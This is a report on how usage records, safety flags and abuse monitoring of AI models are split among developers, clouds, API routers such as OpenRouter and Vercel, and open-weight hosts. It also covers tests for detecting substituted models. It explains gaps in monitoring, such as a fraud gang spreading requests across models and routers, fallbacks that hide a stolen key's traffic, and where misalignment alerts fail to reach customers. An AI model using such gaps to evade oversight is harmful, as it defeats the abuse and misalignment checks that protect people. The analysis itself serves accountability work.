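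Microsoft has a smaller role. In April 2026, while Claude in Foundry was still a preview, Microsoft told customers that it managed the web address that received their requests and collected billing and usage information. It also gave Anthropic each customer's contact details and usage volume. If that practice continues, Anthropic can probably recognise a Foundry customer that also has a direct account. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure Direct Models does not appear to cover Claude, which is not one of those models according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A.

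Anthropic's instructions for reporting problems could help it investigate a shared fault. Foundry's responses carry two request numbers, and Anthropic asks customers to give support staff both so they can find the request in Anthropic's and Azure's systems. A freight company that notices a swapped date can therefore point Anthropic to the exact request. But Anthropic can reread the form only if it kept the content, and it may not have, because Foundry customers can get zero data retention (ZDR) for most Claude models.

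The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies here too. Anthropic tells customers with ZDR who want to use these models to create a separate Azure subscription, a division of their Azure account. Some eligible customers have a temporary exception. Anthropic may keep flagged content longer, for up to two years according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* (June 2026).

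Some European companies will not accept this arrangement. In InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a consultant reported that a large Dutch bank forbade using Claude through Foundry because of how it handled data. InfoQ also wrote that flagged content could leave Azure's boundary even when Claude was hosted on Azure. According to Anthropic's November documentation, that content is kept on Azure infrastructure, so either the practice changed or InfoQ counted review by Anthropic as leaving the boundary. In both accounts Anthropic can review the content, so keeping it on Azure would do little for a bank that objects to outside readers.

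### Claude on Google Cloud

By November 2026, Google was selling Claude in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* covers the version on Agent Platform, the service formerly called Vertex AI. Google operates this version, and Google's rules govern the data. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes an "Anthropic managed" version, which combines Anthropic's own platform with Google's login and billing. It resembles Claude Platform on AWS, so Anthropic probably processes the content, even though the model runs on Google Cloud. Programmers can tell which version a program uses by the name of its software client, which is `AnthropicVertex` for Google's version and `AnthropicGoogleCloud` for Anthropic's.

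For most Claude models on Agent Platform, Google probably keeps no content by default. In August 2026, Google Cloud said that prompt logging was off by default for partner models, which include Claude. Google logs suspicious prompts for up to 90 days under its general abuse rules, but its November page lists this practice under a heading for Google's own models. Customers can turn on a separate feature that copies requests and responses into their own database table, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells those who want zero retention to leave it off. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs to help investigate misuse. A freight company that follows this advice may have the only copy of its clerk's request.

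Google treats Fable and Mythos as "Advanced AI". As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that Google logs all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days, in the customer's chosen region. An administrator must accept extra terms once for each project. These terms are in Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July. Under them, the customer instructs Google to store the content outside the customer's account and to review it with automated tools and, where necessary, human staff. Google may also combine data for this purpose, which could allow it to compare customers, although Google does not say it does so.

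By the same rule, Google also logs everything from Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and from Sonnet 5 and later, when a project uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Two teams at one company could therefore use Claude Opus 5.5 on the same cloud and leave very different records.

Anthropic and Google describe Anthropic's access to Fable content differently. Anthropic tells Agent Platform customers that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google's cloud). Google tells them that they must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because Anthropic requires it. Google already had this condition in August, but said then that only its own tools analysed the logs. By late November, it said that "Google and Model Providers" ran such tools.

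As with Bedrock earlier in the year, both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic's tools examine the logs inside Google's cloud. Anthropic's July 2026 terms allow this for Covered Models but give Anthropic no access to content from its other models there. Google's addendum does not mention the developers, so a customer has to read both companies' terms to learn that Anthropic may be involved. How much Anthropic examines and whether it keeps copies are not public. Google's sharing condition names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the rule for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is uncertain.

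Neither company says that Google sends Anthropic flags or counts from Google's abuse monitoring. For Fable 5, Anthropic could produce its own flags if its tools can examine the logs. For Claude models outside the Advanced AI rules, there is no published route for Google to send safety signals to Anthropic. If Claude Haiku 5.5 began swapping days and months in dates on Agent Platform, Anthropic would probably have to rely on complaints and logs that customers chose to send.

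### How the record holder changes with the model and the cloud

Suppose the freight company uses both a GPT model and Claude Opus 5.5 in Foundry to check customs forms. Microsoft may store the forms that go to GPT, and OpenAI cannot see them. Anthropic processes the forms that go to Claude and receives the classifier scores. If the company moves its Claude work to the same model on Google's Agent Platform, Google processes the forms instead, and Anthropic no longer receives the forms or the scores.

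OpenAI's models have the same problem. Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected Foundry customers on 3 September 2026. The announcement did not mention retention, so Microsoft's usual rules for OpenAI models presumably apply, and those give OpenAI no access to the content. Google logs all Astra prompts and responses on its cloud for up to 30 days in its own storage in the United States, and its November rules allow OpenAI's tools to analyse them. Amazon, by contrast, keeps content from OpenAI's closed models only if a classifier flags it.

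OpenAI also decides which of Google's customers may use its flagship models without this logging. Google's account team submits the request to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably learns which companies have asked. Approval for zero retention on OpenAI's own API does not carry over to Google, and a customer who assumed it did would leave 30 days of content in Google's logs.

Where logs are stored can vary even when Google alone runs the models. Google keeps abuse logs for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon model with looser cybersecurity restrictions inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, but it stores the Fable logs outside the customer's account.

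The dates in the table are those of the documents or document versions that support each entry.

| | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude in Foundry | Claude on Agent Platform (Google managed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Microsoft (May 2026) | Anthropic, on Azure's infrastructure or its own (26 November 2026) | Google (3 November 2026) |
| Content kept from most models | Content for human review (May 2026); up to 30 days according to a moderator (February 2025) | Retained content, including flagged content; no period given (26 November 2026) | Probably none by default (August 2026) |
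| Content kept from Fable and Mythos | Does not apply | 30 days, unless the customer has an exception (November 2026) | Up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exception (23 November 2026) |
| Who can review content | Microsoft (April 2026) | Anthropic (26 November 2026) | Google; model developers' tools can also analyse Advanced AI logs (23 November 2026) |
| Can the developer see content? | No (May 2026) | Yes, while processing it and in anything retained (26 November 2026) | Customers must allow it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (23 November 2026); no access for models that are not Covered Models (July 2026) |
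| Flags or counts sent to the developer | None documented (May 2026) | Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data (26 November 2026) | None documented (23 November 2026) |

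## OpenRouter and other API routers

OpenRouter gives customers access to AI models from many companies through one account and one API. It offered more than 500 models from over 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter knows which customer sent each request and which host answered it, but by default it does not keep the prompt or the answer. The host may keep both but often cannot tell who the customer is. OpenRouter can send the host a code that stands for the end user, which partly restores the link between a request and its sender. Its published terms do not oblige it to report misuse or model failures to developers or hosts.

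### How OpenRouter picks a host

The customer names a model, and OpenRouter chooses which host runs it. For a Claude model, the possible hosts include Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. According to a 2025 version of OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter first rules out hosts that cannot meet the request's requirements, such as giving an answer of a certain length. It then spreads requests over the rest, weighting stable hosts by the inverse square of their price, so a host that charges $1 is four times as likely to get a request as one that charges $2. Since March 2026, OpenRouter has also adjusted its routing for quality by default, because hosts of the same open-weight model can differ.

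If all three Claude hosts charge the same, the price rule gives them equal weight. If a freight company sends 300 customs forms to Claude in a day, each host might then handle about 100. If Claude swapped the day and month on 2% of the forms, each host would have handled about two of the six forms with errors.

When a host returns an error, OpenRouter tries another host. Customers can also list other models to try, so the clerk's answer may come from a different developer's model than the one the company first requested. Customers can restrict which hosts OpenRouter uses. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, part of the documentation for an AI agent called Hermes, includes sample settings that send Claude Fable 5.1 only to Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra only to OpenAI. With these settings, each developer receives all of the customer's requests for its model, though still through OpenRouter.

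### Whose account the host sees

Customers who pay with OpenRouter credits use OpenRouter's own accounts with the hosts. A hospital, a freight company and a fraud gang can therefore all look like one customer to a host such as Amazon. OpenRouter does try to pass on the country each request came from, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026). If a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter also sends a hash, a code that stays the same for each customer but does not reveal the customer's name.

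By default, each OpenRouter account has one such code. If a maker of customs software serves 400 freight companies through one account, the companies all share that code, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the other 399. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the software maker can avoid this by adding a `user` label to each request. OpenRouter includes the label in the hash, so the host sees a different code for each user but never the label. OpenRouter can presumably trace a code back to the account, since it made the code.

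But the label is optional, and OpenRouter does not say whether a user gets the same code at every host. If the codes differ, Amazon and Anthropic could not match a gang's requests even if they compared their records.

Customers can also give OpenRouter their own credentials for a host, an arrangement called "bring your own key". The host then sees the requests under the customer's own account and can compare them with the rest of that customer's traffic. OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys* lists a fee of 5% of the normal price, waived for the first $25,000 of usage each month on the pay-as-you-go plan.

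Bringing a key does not keep every request in the customer's account. By default, if the key fails or reaches its rate limit, OpenRouter sends the request through its own account instead. Suppose the freight company has keys for Bedrock and Google but not for Anthropic, and asks OpenRouter to try Anthropic first. OpenRouter works down this list until a host answers:

| Attempt | Host | Account the host sees |
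|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | OpenRouter's |
| 2 | Amazon Bedrock | The freight company's |
| 3 | Google | The freight company's |
| 4 | Amazon Bedrock | OpenRouter's |
| 5 | Google | OpenRouter's |

This default could hide the surge in traffic that would reveal a stolen login. If a thief sent thousands of requests through the freight company's OpenRouter account, Amazon would see the company's own Bedrock account reach its limit and stay there, while the excess arrived under OpenRouter's name. Customers can turn off the fallback, but their requests may then fail when the key reaches its limit.

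### OpenAI's safety identifier

A company that builds an application on OpenAI's API can add a `safety_identifier` to each request, a stable code meant to identify the end user without naming them. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to hash the user's username or email address to create the code, and to use a session ID for people who have not logged in.

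OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company handles risky requests to GPT-5. Classifiers grade each request by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the requests carry identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can block the offending user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI has a similar rule for suspicious cybersecurity activity, and an organisation that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose all access.

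When requests go through OpenRouter's own account, OpenRouter is the organisation using OpenAI's API, so one customer's misuse could cause all the others to lose access. OpenRouter therefore has a strong commercial reason to send OpenAI some identity even when its customers supply none.

The identifier is much less useful against a campaign spread across applications. Each application maker creates its own codes, so OpenAI cannot tell from them that one person is using two applications. A gang that runs its own application can invent a new code for every request. OpenAI also asks application makers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because it cannot do this for them. The blocks OpenAI describes are for suspicious biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests, so a request for a letter from an invented bank would probably not trigger one.

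The user identifiers could help count how many users a shared fault affects. Fifty cases of swapped dates from fifty users are better evidence of a fault in the model than fifty from one user, whose own instructions might be the cause. But OpenAI presents the identifier only as a defence against abuse, and someone would still have to report the wrong dates.

Using a router can also keep OpenAI's warnings from reaching the customer. OpenAI checks some API traffic for misalignment, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this covers requests through its Responses API but not its Chat Completions API, so coverage depends on which of the two the router uses. Alerts about API traffic go to an address set up in the API project, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. If the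 request ran on OpenRouter's account, the project is OpenRouter's, so an alert about the freight company's AI agent would reach the freight company only if OpenRouter forwarded it.

### What OpenRouter keeps

As of December 2026, OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and the time the model took. It does not delete these activity logs on request. By default, it does not store prompts or answers.

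Customers can opt in to two kinds of content storage. One is a private log for their own debugging, which OpenRouter promises not to use. The other lets OpenRouter use their prompts and answers to improve its product, in exchange for a 1% discount. Under the August 2026 terms, the licence for prompt logging is perpetual and irrevocable, and it allows OpenRouter to sell the content in anonymised form. OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed any.

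This default has two exceptions. In October 2026, OpenRouter announced that it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material, including those under zero data retention (ZDR), and that it might keep flagged content for review and reporting. The second exception applies to hosts in a category called Safety Retention. OpenRouter tells customers that, for these hosts, "OpenRouter or the provider" may retain content from any request to prevent abuse. However, the same page later lists the cases in which OpenRouter itself stores content and does not include this one, so customers cannot be sure whether only the host keeps a copy.

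OpenRouter also holds account data that could connect two accounts belonging to one gang. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenRouter collected email addresses, IP addresses and purchase details, though ConductAtlas lists a newer version dated 31 August 2026. However, OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency, so a gang can avoid using the same payment card for both accounts.

### How zero retention changes the host

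When a customer requires zero data retention (ZDR), OpenRouter excludes hosts that keep content. If it cannot establish a host's policy, it assumes the host keeps content and trains on it. It does not count a host's short-lived memory cache as retention.

This privacy setting can keep all of a customer's requests from reaching the model's developer. According to the June 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, turning it on for Claude models removed Anthropic as a host and left Bedrock and Google. For OpenAI's models, it removed OpenAI and left Microsoft's Azure. A company with its own ZDR agreement with Anthropic still sends its requests through Anthropic's classifiers, but an OpenRouter customer who uses this setting sends them to Amazon or Google, so any flags arise there instead.

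A customer with its own ZDR agreement can avoid this by declaring the agreement on its key, which lets OpenRouter use Anthropic again. OpenRouter does not check the declaration, so if a customer declares an agreement it does not have, the host may store content that the customer's staff believe is not being stored.

Since 18 October 2026, Google has required OpenRouter's customers to accept that Google may keep flagged prompts to its models for up to 90 days. OpenRouter classes this as Safety Retention. By default, it does not send requests from enterprise customers who require ZDR to hosts with this classification, but it still sends other customers' requests to them. A small clinic that turned on ZDR in the spring and has not checked the setting since could therefore have flagged prompts stored at Google.

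Anthropic's Covered Models do not fit a strict ZDR setting either. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenRouter (2026) announced that ZDR was not available for the model. When Anthropic hosts the model, its reviewers can in principle search 30 days of Fable requests from many OpenRouter customers at once, but they would need OpenRouter's help to identify who sent a suspicious request. Anthropic has since allowed certain products built on Claude to offer temporary ZDR for Fable to their eligible business customers, and a router could in principle be one of these products.

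### What OpenRouter can see across models

OpenRouter handles requests to rival developers, so it can see a customer's activity across all of them, which no single developer can. Suppose the fraud gang uses Claude for its bank letter, GPT for the web form and Gemini for the Polish translation, all through one OpenRouter account. Only OpenRouter and the gang would know that one customer sent all three requests. But OpenRouter's default records would show just three ordinary tasks, with their lengths and times, and would not include the name of the invented bank.

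An attacker who spreads hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt over several hosts might be easier to catch at OpenRouter than at any one host, but OpenRouter would have to examine the content as it passed through. It already does this for some purposes, since its terms provide for automated screening for known abuse images and malware. The terms also warn that OpenRouter's and the hosts' monitoring systems will flag unauthorised red teaming (deliberately trying to break a model's safeguards).

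OpenRouter also learns what people use models for. A model labels a small sample of prompts by topic, and OpenRouter stores the labels anonymously unless the customer has opted in to letting it use their content. OpenRouter uses the labels for its public rankings, and in December 2025 it published a broader usage study, *The 2025 State of AI Report*. Such data can show how much programming work moves from Claude to Kimi after a new release. They cannot show whether the answers were right, and they leave out everything customers send directly to Anthropic or Amazon. If legal questions to Claude fell by a third in a week, the data would not show whether lawyers had found a fault or a rival had cut its price.

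OpenRouter can easily detect outright failures. Under its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), it does not charge for a request that returns an error code or an empty answer, so it must be able to recognise both. But an incorrect answer, such as a customs form with the wrong date, counts as a success. If customers reported such errors, OpenRouter could work out each host's error rate, because it knows how many requests each one handled. A high rate at Bedrock alone would suggest a problem in Amazon's serving software, while similar rates at all three hosts would suggest a problem with Claude itself.

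### Who has to report to whom

Most of the reports that OpenRouter's published terms provide for go from the model provider to OpenRouter. Under the enterprise agreement, dated 22 June 2026, OpenRouter may suspend a customer if it detects a breach of a developer's rules or if the model provider reports one to it. The August terms also let OpenRouter suspend a customer simply because the provider asks.

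The August terms and the enterprise agreement's rules on access to models do not require OpenRouter to tell a developer about misuse it has found, or promise that a complaint about wrong dates will reach Anthropic. OpenRouter's private contracts with developers may contain such duties. The only report OpenRouter acknowledges it must make by law is of apparent child sexual abuse material, which goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

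Model developers can still question an unidentified customer through OpenRouter. The August terms require customers to supply any information that OpenRouter reasonably requests to confirm that they follow a model's rules. If Anthropic became suspicious of one hashed code, it could ask OpenRouter to question the customer behind it. A customer who refused to answer could lose access.

It is less clear how much OpenRouter may tell a developer voluntarily. Its 2025 privacy policy reserved the right to disclose personal data to "law enforcement agencies or others", which could include a developer, to enforce its terms or protect people's safety. But in December 2026 it told customers that it shared prompt data only to deliver the service or meet legal duties. The enterprise agreement also treats a customer's prompts, token counts and choice of models as confidential. OpenRouter could probably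 tell Anthropic that complaints about dates had doubled, but it would probably need a hospital's consent to name the hospital or send the faulty appointment letters.

### Vercel's router and software that customers run themselves

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* (2026), it deletes prompts and answers after each request is complete and keeps metadata such as the model, host, cost and duration. Vercel relies on each host's own statement about retention. Requests for a Claude Fable model fail if they require ZDR. For other models, Vercel returns a list of the hosts it skipped and why. A freight company that saves these lists has some evidence of which hosts did not receive its forms.

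Vercel treats the end-user label differently from OpenRouter. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), Vercel forwards the customer's chosen label to the host instead of including it in its own hash. It does this for OpenAI's models on OpenAI, Azure and Bedrock, and for Claude on Bedrock, Google and Claude Platform on AWS. If one host fails and another takes over, the second receives the same label.

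Amazon and Anthropic could therefore find out that they had served the same end user by comparing labels, without exchanging any prompts. Neither has announced that it does this. Using the same label across companies is also worse for privacy than using a separate code at each host. If two of Vercel's customers both use the label `user_123`, a host might mistake two people for one, which is probably why Vercel recommends long random labels or hashes.

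Some requests pass through two routers. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, lets customers place its AI Gateway in front of OpenRouter. OpenRouter can still identify customers who use an OpenRouter credential with the gateway.

Other companies install routing software on their own machines. LiteLLM's *Router* can divide requests among a company's accounts at Azure, Bedrock and elsewhere, and it can track usage in a database that the company runs. Each host sees the company's own account, so it can identify its customer more easily than if the requests came through OpenRouter. But no central service handles the traffic to all the hosts. A bank that uses LiteLLM can compare Claude's error rates on two clouds itself if it keeps the right logs. If the fraud gang uses LiteLLM with an account at each of three clouds, nobody outside the gang has a record of the whole campaign.

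## Open-weight models run by independent hosts

Companies that host an open-weight model do not send usage records to its developer unless a contract requires it. Hosts also run the same weights in different ways, so a failure that a customer reports may come from the model or from one host's set-up. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publishes a set of tests that helps distinguish these causes, and researchers have developed statistical tests to check which model a host is serving. These tests do not need access to customers' data, but they cannot detect misuse and will usually miss rare failures.

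### Why the developer receives no records

A host can download a model's weights, load them into serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, and answer requests without any connection to the developer. The newsletter Interconnected notes that anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3, a download of 1.56 terabytes, "without interacting with its maker". Its developer, Moonshot, may not know how many requests a host handles.

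The number of hosts can grow quickly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter on 27 July 2026. By 5 October, the price-tracking page *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26. If K3 had a fault that appeared on every host, each company could therefore receive just one or two complaints about it.

Most of the usage records probably exist somewhere. In Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, analysts expected the cost to keep most customers from running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own machines. Smaller open-weight models are easier to run privately, and when someone does, only that user has any records.

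### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

A licence could require hosts to report safety problems to the developer, but the K3 licence that Moonshot AI published in July 2026 has no clause about reporting faults or misuse, sharing usage data, or telling Moonshot that a company has begun to host the model. Moonshot doesn't promise to warn hosts about faults either. The licence does require hosts to keep the copyright notice and obey the law, and very large products must display the model's name.

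A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The licence exempts companies that use the model internally and routers that only relay requests.

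These separate agreements could include a duty to report, but their terms are not public. Reuters reported on 26 August 2026 that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3, and had signed similar deals with some smaller clouds. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Data access and the auditing of token counts were among the unresolved issues. If Moonshot won the right to audit token counts, it would know roughly how much each host used the model, and could estimate an error rate from the number of complaints. It would still depend on hosts and customers for the complaints.

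Contract terms can also bind a host's customers. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers from using them to build competing products and from removing proprietary notices. Moonshot probably asked for these terms, and it could also ask for a clause on reporting faults.

Other developers of open-weight models write their own licences, and Moonshot's next model may have different terms from K3's. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the company planned to release that model's weights on 4 November under an open licence.

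### How a host can change a model's behaviour

Hosts often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but the rounding can change its answers. A host can also compress the model's working memory, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. According to SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to serving that model, the recommended settings for AMD chips compress this memory by default, which slightly reduces accuracy.

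The K3 price list gives "fp4", a 4-bit format, for some hosts. These hosts may be serving the weights much as Moonshot published them. The published weights take up 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot had already compressed the model before releasing it. Customers can easily misread the label as a sign that the host compressed the model heavily.

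Sampling settings also affect a model's output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the host's software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes a significant portion of the odd test results that users reported to wrong sampling settings. It responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own API whenever the model reasons before answering. An independent host can allow other values.

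The remaining differences arise in how the host prepares the input and reads the output. A chat template turns a conversation into one string of text, with markers that separate the speakers. A tool-call parser picks out tool calls, which are requests by the model to use another program, from the text the model produces. If a customs program lets Kimi look up tariff codes in a database, Kimi writes a request for the lookup, and the parser must recognise it and pass it on in the right format.

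vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what can go wrong. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it a standard set of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this set and no invalid ones. The vLLM set-up, with the weights Moonshot had published, produced 218 valid calls.

The engineer then built the prompts by hand instead of having vLLM apply the chat template, and most of the failures disappeared. This suggested that the problem was in the template rather than the weights. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares. Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.

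There were two smaller problems. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The parser also discarded calls the model labelled `search:2` because it required the full label, `functions.search:2`.

After Moonshot and the engineer corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Moonshot could fix the fault without customer records, but only because an outsider had noticed the problem and traced its cause.

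More than 300 tool calls still failed. In some, the model called a tool that the customer had not offered in that request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. According to the post, this is a known tendency of the model. On Moonshot's API, a component called the Enforcer prevents it by blocking any tool not on the customer's list. Moonshot's API also corrects old tool-call labels before they reach the model.

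A customer who compared the two services would probably blame vLLM for the invented tools, although the weakness is in the weights and Moonshot's software hides it. Moonshot's own service is therefore an imperfect standard for judging hosts. It shows how well the model can work with all of Moonshot's safeguards, but Moonshot did not release all of them.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The 4,000 requests came from the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to each host and to Moonshot's API, then compares their tool calls. Moonshot released it because the model's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors", according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025).

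At first, Moonshot gave each host a single similarity score, based on how often its answers ended in each way and how many of its tool calls were valid or had format errors. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of the project, lists scores for the K2-0905 version of the model. Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service scored 99.26%, NovitaAI 92.87%, Groq and Fireworks about 89%, and Nebius 70.49%. Chutes and AtlasCloud scored just under 50%. These results are old, and the hosts may have fixed their set-ups since.

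A score based on totals can miss serious errors. If a host called tools exactly as often as Moonshot's API but on the wrong requests, its totals would still match. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a later version of the test for the open-source evaluation tool EvalScope, replays 2,000 of the prompts and checks, request by request, whether the host called a tool where Moonshot's API did.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came on prompts where Moonshot's API also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. The repaired vLLM set-up had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, giving an F1 score of 83.6%.

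EvalScope gives an F1 score of 0.73 as a rough pass mark for K2 Thinking. The mark is probably so low because the model's output is partly random, so even a host that runs it correctly won't get the same decision every time. The test also checks whether each tool call has the right format. This check is necessary because the repaired vLLM set-up would have passed on its F1 score even though 24% of its tool calls were invalid.

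Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. It has six checks:

| Check | What it tests | Moonshot's own score for K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the sampling settings | Hosts must pass before the other checks |
| OCRBench | Image input, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | How the host prepares varied images for the model | 78.8 |
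| AIME 2025 | Long answers to mathematics problems, which expose memory bugs and harm from compression | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and in what format | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench | A complete programming task | Not listed; Moonshot has not released this test |

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard. It gives hosts early access to new models so they can find mistakes before customers do.

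In mid-November 2026, Moonshot's page for the verifier still covered K2.6, although K3 had been out since July. Moonshot does not appear to have published an edition for K3 or K3.1 Pro. A customer can still send its own test prompts to Moonshot's API and to a K3 host and compare the answers, but has no official scores to check them against.

Moonshot also has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with the hosts it tests, and it used the 2025 announcement to promote its own API. However, other evidence supports the general finding. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis ran the same mathematics exam 32 times on each host and found surprising differences between hosts.

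### Statistical tests of which model a host serves

Researchers had found similar differences before the first Kimi verifier. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a host's answers could plausibly have come from the published weights. The test requires neither an answer key nor the host's cooperation, so a customer can run it on its own type of work.

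The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the host match at 15, and a pair with one from each matches at 9. The estimated distance between the models is 12 + 15 − 2 × 9 = 9, before scaling. If the host serves the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

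Chance alone produces some distance between the two groups. To estimate how much, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ. In simulations with known changes, such as compression and added watermarks, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time with ten answers per prompt.

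In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (one model at one host) across nine companies and four versions of Meta's Llama model. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision model and a common 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints (35%) were flagged: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the hosts before publication.

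Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a host's version can differ from the original without being worse. On programming problems, where Gao and colleagues could check the answers, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. The test also cannot identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a wrong setting or a different model.

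These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies today. Newer work has tried to make such tests harder to evade. A dishonest host could recognise many repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model. To avoid this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one request per prompt and works with ordinary questions. The test ranks the host's answer among several generated from the trusted weights. If the models are the same, each rank should occur about equally often over many prompts.

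A host might also use a cheaper version for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests needed to detect this. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to the cheaper version, and each of its answers shows a detectable sign with probability q. The chance of seeing no sign in m requests is then about e^(−εqm), so keeping that chance below δ takes about ln(1/δ) ÷ (εq) requests.

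The paper tested this on a very small model (0.6 billion parameters), comparing a 4-bit version with the 16-bit original. On prompts that allowed many different answers, q was 0.42. A tester would need about 72 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a sign if the host compressed one request in ten, and eight if it compressed them all. On prompts with few plausible answers, q was 0.06. The test wrongly flags the original model about 5% of the time, so these prompts could not reveal the compression, and the choice of prompts can therefore matter more than their number.

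*Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes hosts that always deviate from those that deviate only at certain times. A host might, for example, serve the correct model at night and a compressed one when traffic is heavy. Neither of the paper's two measures of deviation had much detectable association with accuracy on difficult science questions. So a customer who needs correct customs forms has reason to test the model on those forms as well as check its identity.

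Testers can use similar methods on closed models if they have access to the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

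Other methods require more from the host. *IMMACULATE* (2026) builds checks into vLLM and audits randomly selected requests using verifiable computation, in which the host supplies evidence that it ran the agreed model. Checking only a sample reduces the computation required. Gao and colleagues noted that an earlier method took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. But a host that wants to hide a substitution has little reason to install such software unless its customers insist. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) avoids this problem by using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their customers.

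### What outside testing can replace

Outside tests can often replace a host's records for finding the source of a known failure. Suppose the freight company notices that K3 swaps the day and the month on some customs forms. It can send one of these forms 50 times each to its usual host, two other hosts and Moonshot's API. If only the usual host makes the error, that host's set-up is the likely cause. The only customer data anyone has to reveal is the form the freight company chose to send.

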